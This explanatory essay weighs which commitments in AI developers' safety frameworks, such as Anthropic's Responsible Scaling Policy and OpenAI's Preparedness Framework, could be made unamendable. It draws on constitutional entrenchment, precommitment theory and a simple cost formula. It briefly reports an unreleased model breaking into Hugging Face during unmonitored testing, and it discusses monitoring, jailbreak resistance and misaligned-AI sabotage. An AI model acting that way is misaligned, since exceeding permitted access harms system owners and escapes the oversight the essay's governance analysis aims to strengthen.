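# Which commitments in frontier AI safety frameworks could be made unamendable

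## How safety frameworks work and what it means to make a clause unamendable

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, sets out how it will assess and limit their catastrophic risks. Frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments, which require stated safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, which it describes as a guide for spotting progress in dangerous capabilities and planning the company's response.

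Developers write their own safety frameworks and revise them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was the ninth version, and five of the nine date from between late February and early July 2026. Many of these revisions are welcome, since knowledge about AI risk changes fast and a rule from 2023 may describe a danger badly. But a company can also use a revision to loosen a promise just when keeping it becomes expensive. Some national constitutions address a similar worry by making a few provisions unamendable. Whether a safety framework could do the same depends partly on how frameworks operate, so it helps to follow one commitment from start to finish.

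### One commitment, from threshold to release

Anthropic sets two thresholds for the risk that a model helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Both definitions leave a lot to judgment. Anthropic doesn't quantify "significantly help", and it revised the definition for novel weapons as recently as May 2026.

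To find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic's staff run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, and bring in outside testers where they think it appropriate. The RSP does not fix these tests in advance. The 2023 version relied on prespecified evaluations, but in October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The company now publishes the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

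For models over the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of safeguards it labels ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, which are separate models that screen what users type and what the main model answers, and access rules for trusted users who need exemptions. Staff and outside bug-hunters also keep looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model past its restrictions. Security controls protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run without the classifiers. For models over the higher threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong across a wider set of uses.

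Alongside these plans, Anthropic publishes stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For novel weapons, meeting them would probably require security at about the fourth level of a scale from RAND, a research institute. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone.

In the last step, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is separate from the shareholders and helps choose the board. The board and the LTBT must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other developers' models already create.

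OpenAI's process is similar. The company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sorts models into two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. Staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on whether the safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

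These if-then commitments had a serious test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, Astra. Its earlier models had reached only High. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, meaning that, given the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards, so the commitment had some effect. But OpenAI's own staff decided whether the model had met the threshold, and they would also judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

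### The frameworks in force in December 2026

Anthropic last updated its public page on the RSP on 2 December 2026. The update did not change the policy's text, and Anthropic still linked version 3.4, effective since 8 July, as the current one. Between late May and December, Anthropic changed the page's subtitle from a line about anticipating emerging threats to "A voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems."

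The latest Preparedness Framework that OpenAI is known to have published dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, saying that most of the document goes back to December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. Before the announcement, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. Nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. It samples every token (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes), aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to computing costs.

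This episode is a reason for caution about freezing a whole framework, since a list of safeguards fixed in 2023 would probably not have included token-level monitoring. A sceptic could respond that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in the same month that a model first came up against the framework's highest level. Both readings fit what happened, so a permanent core has to leave room for new safeguards and also guard against a developer rewriting its rules just as they start to matter.

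Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published frameworks, most of them after a group of companies promised to do so at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nearly all of what these frameworks contain remains company policy, though legislators have borrowed from it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that build on such frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic still address their legal obligations in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic covers statutory requirements in separate compliance documents and calls the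 RSP voluntary and "a living document".

Readers have sometimes taken these policies to be more binding than they are. This is understandable, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a reference to "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that promise in version 3.0. On the day of that change, an Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, predicted that some people would be upset to lose the sense that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Ulysses's crew had orders to ignore him, but Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP, as the insider also pointed out.

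### How constitutions protect a core

Constitutional lawyers call a clause entrenched if it is harder to change than ordinary law, and unamendable if the amendment procedure cannot remove or weaken it at all. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 contains the best-known written list of what cannot be amended. Amending most of the document takes two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. This has happened more than sixty times. Article 79(3) bars amendments that affect the division of the federation into states, the principle that the states take part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state whose officials and courts are subject to law.

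Article 79(3) protects principles and leaves the details open to amendment. Germany has merged states and admitted new ones without trouble, because the article guarantees only that the country will be divided into states. The Federal Constitutional Court has also read the article narrowly. In 1970 it upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance of post and telephones and replaced review by the courts with review by a body appointed by parliament. Three of the eight judges dissented because they thought the amendment violated the protected principles. The court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). Perhaps the article deters people from proposing bad amendments, or perhaps the court has not yet faced a hard enough case.

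Two gaps in the German text matter to anyone drafting an unamendable core. First, Article 79(3) does not list itself among the provisions it protects, so a parliament that read it literally might repeal it and then amend those provisions. Most German scholars reply that the article protects itself by implication, but a drafter can avoid the dispute by adding a line that says so. The second gap is deliberate. Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, so they can replace even the provisions that nobody may amend. Companies also replace their frameworks. Anthropic called version 3.0 of its framework a comprehensive rewrite, and a clause protected only from amendment would have disappeared with the old document.

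India's constitution has an unamendable core that its text does not list. Article 368 sets out how Parliament may amend the constitution and exempts no provision. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the head of a Hindu monastery challenged land-reform laws and the constitutional amendments that shielded them. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to six, that Parliament may amend any article, including those on fundamental rights, as long as it leaves the constitution's "basic structure" intact. Part of the court's reasoning was that to amend a thing is to change it while it remains the same thing, so a power to amend cannot include a power to destroy.

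The judges in the majority disagreed about what the basic structure contains. Chief Justice Sikri listed the supremacy of the constitution, democratic and republican government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism, among other features, and colleagues offered their own lists. In 1976 Parliament tried to settle the matter by declaring its amending power unlimited and closed to judicial review, but the court struck down that declaration in *Minerva Mills* (1980). India's approach makes courts better able than Germany's list does to block attacks that no drafter foresaw, but nobody knows exactly where the protected core ends until a court rules.

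Yaniv Roznai's *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) gives a general theory of unamendable clauses based on delegation. The people who make a constitution hold what Roznai calls primary constituent power. A parliament that amends it holds only a secondary power, which the constitution gave it, so it may not use that power to destroy the constitution. On this view, an unamendable clause limits the parliament but leaves the people free to make a new constitution. Such clauses have also become more common. By Roznai's count, fewer than a fifth of the constitutions written between 1789 and 1944 contained one, compared with more than half of those written from 1989 to 2013.

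### Degrees of entrenchment

Drafters can choose how hard a clause is to amend, up to making it fully unamendable. For each degree, the table gives a constitutional example and a form it might take in a safety framework.

| Degree | Constitutional example | Possible form in a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | The UK Parliament can change constitutional law by an ordinary act | Management edits the policy like any other |
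| Notice or delay | Sweden's parliament must pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between | The company publishes a proposed change months before it takes effect |
| Larger majority or second consent | Germany needs two-thirds in both chambers | Three-quarters of the board must agree, or an outside body must consent |
| No amendment | Article 79(3) of the Basic Law | No procedure in the policy can remove or weaken the clause |

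Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy is near the top of the table. The company's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company need not publish a new version before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

Drafters can combine these devices and limit how long they last. The United States Constitution barred amendments to its protection of the slave trade until 1808. The precedent is ugly, but a time limit would suit AI safety, where few people would vouch for a rule twenty years ahead.

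Going from requiring a very large majority to banning amendment altogether is a bigger step than the others on the scale. Requiring a larger majority makes a clause harder to change but still leaves a lawful way to change it. If amendment is banned, a company that badly wants the change must replace the whole document, read the clause so loosely that it has no effect, or break it openly. Sometimes the drafter wants this, because an open breach is easier to see than a tidy revision. But a mistaken clause also does more damage when it cannot be amended than it would at any other point on the scale.

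### What a company policy lacks

A court can declare an amendment void under Article 79(3), and citizens, opposition parties and state governments can bring a case and would notice if the government ignored the ruling. The basic structure doctrine exists because one man in Kerala had the right to sue. A safety framework has no court to enforce it and no citizens to bring cases unless someone supplies them. Under version 3.4, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on what the policy means and, together with the chief executive, proposes changes to it, so the officer acts as both court and government.

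Anthropic has built some partial substitutes. Staff can report violations anonymously, at least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full, and roughly once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can demand an external review of a Risk Report. A determined employee or trustee could use these checks to put pressure on the company, but all of them come from the same document, which the company can amend.

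Roznai's theory is also hard to apply here because it requires a principal separate from the agent, as a people is separate from its parliament. When a board both adopts and amends a policy, the principal and agent are the same few people, and it is hard to say on whose behalf the board's earlier decision should bind its later one. A clause in such a policy can be labeled unamendable and still be only a statement of intent. To make it binding, the company has to give an outsider the power to enforce it or block changes to it, through its corporate charter, a contract, a trust with a veto, or a statute.

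Voluntary action can still be worthwhile. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as voluntary and unilateral steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes such measures, it can end them unilaterally.

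### Four candidates

Four commitments have the best claim to a place in a permanent core:

- **The link between capability and safeguards:** more dangerous models must have stronger protections, whatever the thresholds and protections happen to be at the time.
- **The pause promise:** the company stops or delays training or release when the required safeguards are missing.
- **The duty to disclose revisions:** the company publishes every change to the framework and explains it.
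- **Board approval of changes:** management cannot alter the framework on its own authority.

The first question about each clause is what the company might learn about AI risk that would justify weakening it. If nothing plausible comes to mind, the next question is who outside the company could stop it from weakening the clause anyway.

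## Deciding whether a commitment is fit to be permanent

A company that makes a clause permanent puts its present judgment ahead of its later judgment. This is usually a mistake, because later leaders will have seen more evidence than present ones. It can be the right choice when the company can foresee that something other than evidence, such as a rival's launch or a difficult funding round, will push those leaders to drop the clause.

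### The case for binding yourself in advance

Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) studies precommitment, in which people restrict their own later choices because they expect to choose badly, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. The first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, lists what people guard against: passion, a change in what they want, and time inconsistency, in which the plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out. They protect themselves by removing options, making them harder to choose, delaying them, or avoiding knowledge of them. Most of these devices have a counterpart in a safety framework. An unamendable clause removes an option, a rule requiring an outside body's consent makes it harder to choose, and a notice period delays it.

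*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that time inconsistency can lead even a well-informed, benevolent policymaker to a worse outcome, without any weakness of will. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but would build dams and levees if houses stood there. If people believed that the government would never build these defences, they would live elsewhere. Because they know it will, they build on the flood plain, and the government then protects them. Each decision is sensible at the time, yet the government would have done better to bind itself in advance not to build the defences.

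The two economists reduced the problem to two periods. In the first, people choose an action x₁ based partly on the policy π₂ they expect the government to adopt in the second. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as fixed and picks the best policy given that action. It therefore ignores the effect of π₂ on the final outcome through x₁, which is the effect of π₂ on x₁ multiplied by the total effect of x₁ on the outcome. If that product is zero, the government loses nothing by waiting. Otherwise, it could do better by committing in advance.

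A drafter can look for the same missing term in a safety framework by asking who is relying today on a clause to last. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the company's early commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but saw its purpose as helping to turn such promises into law. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is even partly right, people made choices they could not easily reverse because of promises the company was able to withdraw.

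Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice when a policymaker departed from them, and a slow procedure for changing them except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress could legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after two years. Even this classic argument for rules therefore supports only making amendment slow, and a drafter who wants to ban amendment completely needs a further reason.

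A model of saving may supply part of that reason. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos (2006) studied people who expect both to face temptation and to learn something new about their needs. They found that the best arrangement for these people always includes a minimum level of savings, though people who face no temptation do best with complete freedom. A permanent clause can work like that minimum if it forbids weakening a commitment but allows strengthening it. This only works where people can agree on which changes are stronger and which are weaker. They can usually agree about disclosure, but safeguards are harder because a company might sensibly spend less on guarding model weights to spend more on security everywhere else.

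By 2000 Elster had come to doubt how far the story of Ulysses applies to politics. In the preface to his book, he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-makers mainly bind themselves. He points out that Ulysses constrained his rowers too, by putting wax in their ears. Founders of an AI company who write a permanent core will likewise bind directors and executives who have not joined yet.

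### The dead hand of the past

After the revolution of 1688, the English Parliament submitted itself and its posterity "for ever" to William and Mary. A century later, Edmund Burke cited this as proof that the English had given up any right to choose their own governors. Thomas Paine (1791) replied in *Rights of Man* that no parliament had the power to bind later generations for ever, and called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies. If people could repeal a law but didn't, Paine took that as consent. He concluded that clauses meant to last for ever "become null, by attempting to become immortal," because a law that nobody can repeal can never gain consent in this way.

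In a letter to James Madison of September 1789, Thomas Jefferson tried to calculate how long one generation may bind the next. He worked out from Buffon's mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years. He argued that a power of repeal is no substitute for expiry, because repeal has to get past factions, bribery and unequal representation. He therefore thought a law with an end date was easier to manage than one that people must organise to remove.

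Madison replied in February 1790 that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each expiry date would breed factions and risk a gap with no government at all. He also thought that the dead could sometimes bind the living fairly, as when a country borrows money to repel a conquest and later generations share the benefit. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Stephen Holmes argues that inherited rules can protect the procedures by which later generations deliberate, so those generations may govern themselves better with the rules than without them.

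The moral complaint is weaker for companies, because directors choose to join a board, can read its rules first, and can resign, whereas few people choose the country whose constitution governs them. But Paine also argued that circumstances keep changing, and that what one age finds right another may find wrong. This argument is stronger for AI than it was for England, as Anthropic's frequent revisions of its policy suggest. Holmes's defence supports a duty to publish revisions better than it supports a fixed list of safeguards, because the duty leaves later leaders free to choose safeguards and helps everyone else argue with them.

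### Rigid commitments as a double-edged sword

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, made a modern version of the complaint when the company published that version in February 2026. He called any rigid commitment in such a policy "a double-edged sword" because it makes it harder for the company to do the wrong thing if the drafters foresee the future well enough, but harder to do the right thing if they don't. So the less confident they are that they can word a commitment that will hold up, the more they should worry about making it.

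Karnofsky also described how a bad rule can do harm even when everyone obeys it. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may meet its letter and ignore its purpose, and they may spend effort on it that would reduce more risk elsewhere. If crossing a threshold would force the company to stop work, the people who assess a model feel pressure to conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold. Karnofsky didn't think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt that pressure himself. He still thought it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, but he wanted revision to involve less friction than he had met in pushing for version 3.0, which took about a year.

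Later events supported his view that the future is hard to foresee, partly by casting doubt on his own expectations. In February he did not find it plausible that other developers would match a slowdown by Anthropic. By September, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts, Anthropic's chief executive had written that the industry must slow its progress on frontier capabilities, OpenAI's had agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction right. Agreeing to the idea is much easier than slowing down, but a clause drafted in February on the assumption that rivals would never match a slowdown would have looked dated by the autumn.

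Mowshowitz objected that public anger at broken commitments was what had enforced them. He wrote that aspirations make a company more likely to do something but constrain it very little once it decides otherwise. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argued that people want commitments so that they can rely on them when conditions become unfavourable. Yet Mowshowitz also wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to go through with a senseless pause just because it had promised one, and Thomas thought it had proved extremely hard to set sensible, precise thresholds years in advance. Both sides therefore agree that companies can make promises they should not keep, and they need a way to tell those promises from the ones worth protecting.

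### Five tests for a clause

Before making a clause permanent, a drafter should be able to say five things about it:

1. The clause stays right across the plausible futures.
2. The drafter can predict the pressure to drop it.
3. Outsiders can recognise a breach.
4. The clause makes sense whatever rivals do.
5. If it proves mistaken, the company can live with it at little cost.

To check whether a clause will stay right, the drafter can imagine several very different futures and ask whether a well-meaning company would want the clause gone in any of them. Models might turn out much less dangerous than people feared, a government might take over the testing, or the main danger might be something that no framework lists today. A clause that names a number or a technique will rarely stay right in all of these futures, and companies have already had to revise several of their thresholds.

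Making a commitment permanent is precommitment rather than stubbornness when its drafters can predict the pressure to break it, as Ulysses could predict that his ship would pass the Sirens. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the AI companies, who could recall only one exception to the rule that they renege on expensive safety promises when the time comes to keep them. Yudkowsky was speaking from memory and not from a count, but his remark suggests looking at clauses that would delay a product, cost a lot of money or force the company to admit something embarrassing. If a drafter can't describe a situation in which leaders would want to drop a clause for bad reasons, there may be no temptation to guard against.

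The requirement that a breach be recognisable comes from Kydland and Prescott's preference for simple rules. Anyone can check whether a company published a new version of its framework before that version took effect, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether its safeguards were "adequate." A company can therefore keep a vague clause in its framework permanently without following it.

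Clauses that depend on what rivals do are hard to apply even when everyone acts in good faith. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic finds it very hard to know how well competitors control their risks, or even what their unreleased models can do. A permanent clause tied to those facts would leave the company arguing about evidence it doesn't have. A clause that ignores rivals avoids this problem, but if it slows the company down, the competitive disadvantage may grow with every advance rivals make. An escape clause, which lets a developer relax its commitments if rivals do not match them, limits that disadvantage by restoring much of the discretion the drafter wanted to remove.

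To judge how much harm a mistake could do, the drafter should consider the worst plausible one. A permanent duty to publish notices that nobody needs would waste some staff time, but a permanent testing rule that no longer measures the danger could leave a company falsely confident that its most capable model is safe, with no lawful way to correct the rule.

### Weighing bad removals against good ones

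Few clauses will do equally well on all five tests, so it helps to put the trade-off into a formula. Suppose that the company's leaders propose to remove a clause at some later date, and would succeed under the ordinary procedure. Let q be the chance that they have bad reasons, L the loss if a bad removal succeeds, and C the cost of blocking a good one. An effective ban on removal saves L with probability q and costs C with probability 1 − q. Unamendability therefore pays if:

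qL > (1 − q)C

A hurdle, such as a waiting period or a requirement for outside consent, blocks only some removals. If it blocks a share b of the bad ones and a share g of the good ones, it pays if:

bqL > g(1 − q)C

A well-designed hurdle blocks a much larger share of bad changes (b) than of good ones (g), because people with good reasons for a change can explain them more easily than people with bad reasons can.

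Each inequality compares one device with ordinary amendment. A drafter also has to compare the devices with each other, since a clause that passes the test for a ban might do better still behind a hurdle. The easiest way is to divide the expected loss from bad removals by the expected cost of blocking good ones:

R = qL / ((1 − q)C)

A hurdle is better than ordinary amendment when R is greater than g/b. A ban is better than the hurdle when R is greater than (1 − g)/(1 − b).

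Four of the five tests bear on q or C. If a clause stays right across plausible futures and does not depend on rivals, the company will seldom have a good reason to remove it, so q is high. Predictable pressure to remove the clause also raises q, and C is low if the company can tolerate a mistake. The remaining test, whether outsiders can recognise a breach, matters because the formula assumes that a ban works, but a company that cannot remove a clause may quietly stop following it. If a ban prevents only a share a of bad removals, the left side of the first inequality shrinks to aqL.

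People will disagree most about q. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) poses the problem by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. For safety frameworks, a workable answer is to call a removal bad if the people who adopted the clause would have refused it even knowing everything the company has since learned about AI risk. A company could then justify a removal by discovering that a danger was imaginary, but not by running short of revenue. It is harder to say whether a rival's lead would justify one, which is another reason to keep clauses that depend on rivals out of a permanent core.

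In *Silent Revision*, Louis Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the changes, the companies did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. We would expect this difference if some companies preferred not to defend their weakenings in public. But a company can also weaken a rule because the rule was bad, and Zhu measured the direction of changes, not the motives behind them, so the 75% should not be read as an estimate of q. A drafter could get a better estimate by listing past removals of similar clauses and asking, for each one, whether the people who adopted the clause would have agreed to its removal.

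### Three cases with invented numbers

The table applies the formula to three clauses. All the numbers are invented, and L and C can be in any unit as long as it is the same for both. The hurdle has b = 0.7 and g = 0.2 for all three clauses, so it is better than ordinary amendment when R is above about 0.29, and a ban is better than the hurdle when R is above about 2.67.

| Clause (invented numbers) | q | L | C | Ban: qL against (1 − q)C | Hurdle: bqL against g(1 − q)C | R | Verdict |
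|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose revisions | 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 against 0.2 | 1.68 against 0.04 | 12 | Make it permanent |
| Pause promise | 0.4 | 6 | 5 | 2.4 against 3.0 | 1.68 against 0.6 | 0.8 | Put it behind a hurdle |
| Numerical threshold | 0.2 | 5 | 8 | 1.0 against 6.4 | 0.7 against 1.28 | 0.16 | Leave it open |

The second table gives the points at which each verdict changes if one estimate moves and the others stay where they are.

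| Clause | Verdict changes to | If q is | Or L is | Or C is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose revisions | Hurdle | below 0.47 | below 0.67 | above 4.5 |
| Pause promise | Permanent | above 0.69 | above 20 | below 1.5 |
| Pause promise | Leave it open | below 0.19 | below 2.1 | above 14 |
| Numerical threshold | Hurdle | above 0.31 | above 9.1 | below 4.4 |

The disclosure duty has a high q because few discoveries about AI risk would justify hiding a change to the framework, and a low C because an unnecessary notice does little harm. A loyal employee who put q at 0.5 and a hostile critic who put it at 0.9 would both make the duty permanent. Someone might argue that C is above 4.5 because explanations of changes would often expose security weaknesses, but a drafter could address this with a narrow exception for such details. Weak enforcement is a bigger worry because, with these numbers,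 a ban is better than the hurdle only if it prevents more than three in four bad removals, though it is better than ordinary amendment even if it prevents only one in ten.

The pause promise is the closest case. A ban would beat ordinary amendment if q rose from 0.4 to just above 0.45, if L rose above 7.5, or if C fell below 4, and reasonable people could easily differ by that much. They would still have little reason to choose a ban, because the hurdle does better over a much wider range. The strongest challenge comes from people who think L is enormous. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Anyone who agrees might set L far above 20. But R does not change if L and C both grow tenfold, and the same person should probably raise C too, since on some views a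 careful company that stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones.

For the numerical threshold, q is low because companies often have honest reasons to change a number, and C is high because a wrong number can direct safeguards at the wrong models. A ban would need q above 0.62 to match ordinary amendment. A stricter hurdle would not help either, because even if it blocked every bad change, it would prevent an expected loss of 1.0 but cause an expected loss of 1.28 by blocking good changes. A more selective hurdle might work, such as a panel of outside experts who could approve a well-supported change within days, but it would have to block fewer than about 11% of good changes.

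Jefferson's expiry date could also change these verdicts. Much of C comes from the years a company spends stuck with a mistake, so a clause that nobody can amend for two years has a lower C than the same clause with no end date. The expiry date weakens the protection somewhat, because leaders who want to drop the clause for bad reasons can wait for it to expire.

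## Making the link between capability and safeguards permanent

A company could permanently promise stronger protections for more dangerous models, even if it leaves its numerical thresholds open to revision. Few executives would publicly oppose this promise. But whoever decides how dangerous a model is also decides when the promise applies, so a company could avoid strengthening protections by rating a model as less dangerous, without changing the promise's wording.

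### The rule, the mapping and the details

An if-then commitment has three layers, which are easy to see in Anthropic's commitment on biological and chemical weapons:

- **The bare rule:** a more dangerous model must have stronger safeguards.
- **The mapping:** a model that crosses a particular threshold must meet a particular standard. Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections to models over the lower weapons threshold.
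- **The details:** these are the tests that show whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the classifiers, access rules and security controls that make up the standard.

The table applies the five tests for a permanent clause to each layer.

| Test | Bare rule | Mapping | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right across plausible futures | Yes | For a few years at best | Rarely |
| Predictable pressure to drop it | Strong | Strong | Mixed, since many changes are honest |
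| Outsiders can recognise a breach | Partly | Yes, if the company publishes the standard | For numbers, but seldom for security controls |
| Makes sense whatever rivals do | Yes | Not for the costliest standards | Mostly |
| Cheap to live with if mistaken | Yes | No | No |
| Verdict | Permanent | Behind a hurdle | Open |

A bare rule that more capable models need stronger safeguards would still work after almost any change in the evidence. It requires little if models turn out to be less dangerous than people feared, and it covers new dangers without amendment. The drafter does need to refer to "safeguards" rather than restrictions on every user. OpenAI planned to give selected testers, and later other defenders, more of its Astra model's cyber abilities than ordinary users get. A rule requiring tighter restrictions on every user might forbid that, but a rule about safeguards can allow it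 by counting vetting and monitoring as protection.

Developers will predictably face pressure to drop the rule because safeguards are expensive. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that raising security standards in its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

Outsiders can check the rule only in part. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. So the more dangerous model had stronger protection of this kind. Outsiders can't judge from these figures whether 91.5% is enough, since other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

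This gap exists because the rule ranks safeguards without setting their level. Write d for a model's danger and s for the strength of its safeguards. The rule requires that if d(A) > d(B), then s(A) > s(B). A company could halve the strength of every safeguard and still comply, because the ranking would be the same. Making the bare rule permanent is therefore worth doing mainly because the company gives up so little by doing it, and most of the protection has to come from the mapping.

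The mapping from capabilities to safeguards is a poor candidate for permanence because it sets standards that may prove unaffordable or impossible to meet. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky believes that nobody can currently reach the fifth level of RAND's security scale. If a permanent clause required that level, a company would have to either stop work or break its own commitment. The details change even faster, and most of them should stay open to amendment.

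### From safety levels to plans and recommendations

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models and safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and a model at a given level needed the safeguards with the same number. In October 2024 the company separated capability thresholds from required safeguards, which let it strengthen safeguards for one dangerous ability without treating the whole model as more dangerous. Version 2.1 of the policy, in March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below. Anthropic explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels."

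These versions presented the mapping as something Anthropic would follow unilaterally, although a footnote contained an escape clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split the mapping into two columns, one for the company's own plans and one for what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. The table summarises both columns as of version 3.4.

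| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of biological or chemical weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups |
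| Misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attack testing and externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument that neither state-backed users, malicious insiders nor the models themselves will cause catastrophe |

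Anthropic's own promises are firmest where the safeguards already exist. For misaligned AI, it plans to report on the risk, although it also expects to meet the industry standard. For automated research, its plan draws on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". It adds that it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and would lower it only if competitors did not adopt something similar. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not reduce any protection already in place.

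Anthropic justified the split by arguing that a careful developer that stopped to build safeguards could fall behind, leaving the developers with the weakest protections to set the pace. This is a serious argument against a company promising an expensive standard on its own, but not against the bare rule, because a company can rank the protections on its own models whatever its rivals do. The history also supports leaving the mapping amendable. If Anthropic had frozen the mapping in version 2.2, it would have permanently committed itself to standards for higher levels that, according to GovAI, it had never clearly defined.

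OpenAI words its link more firmly. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release. But in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

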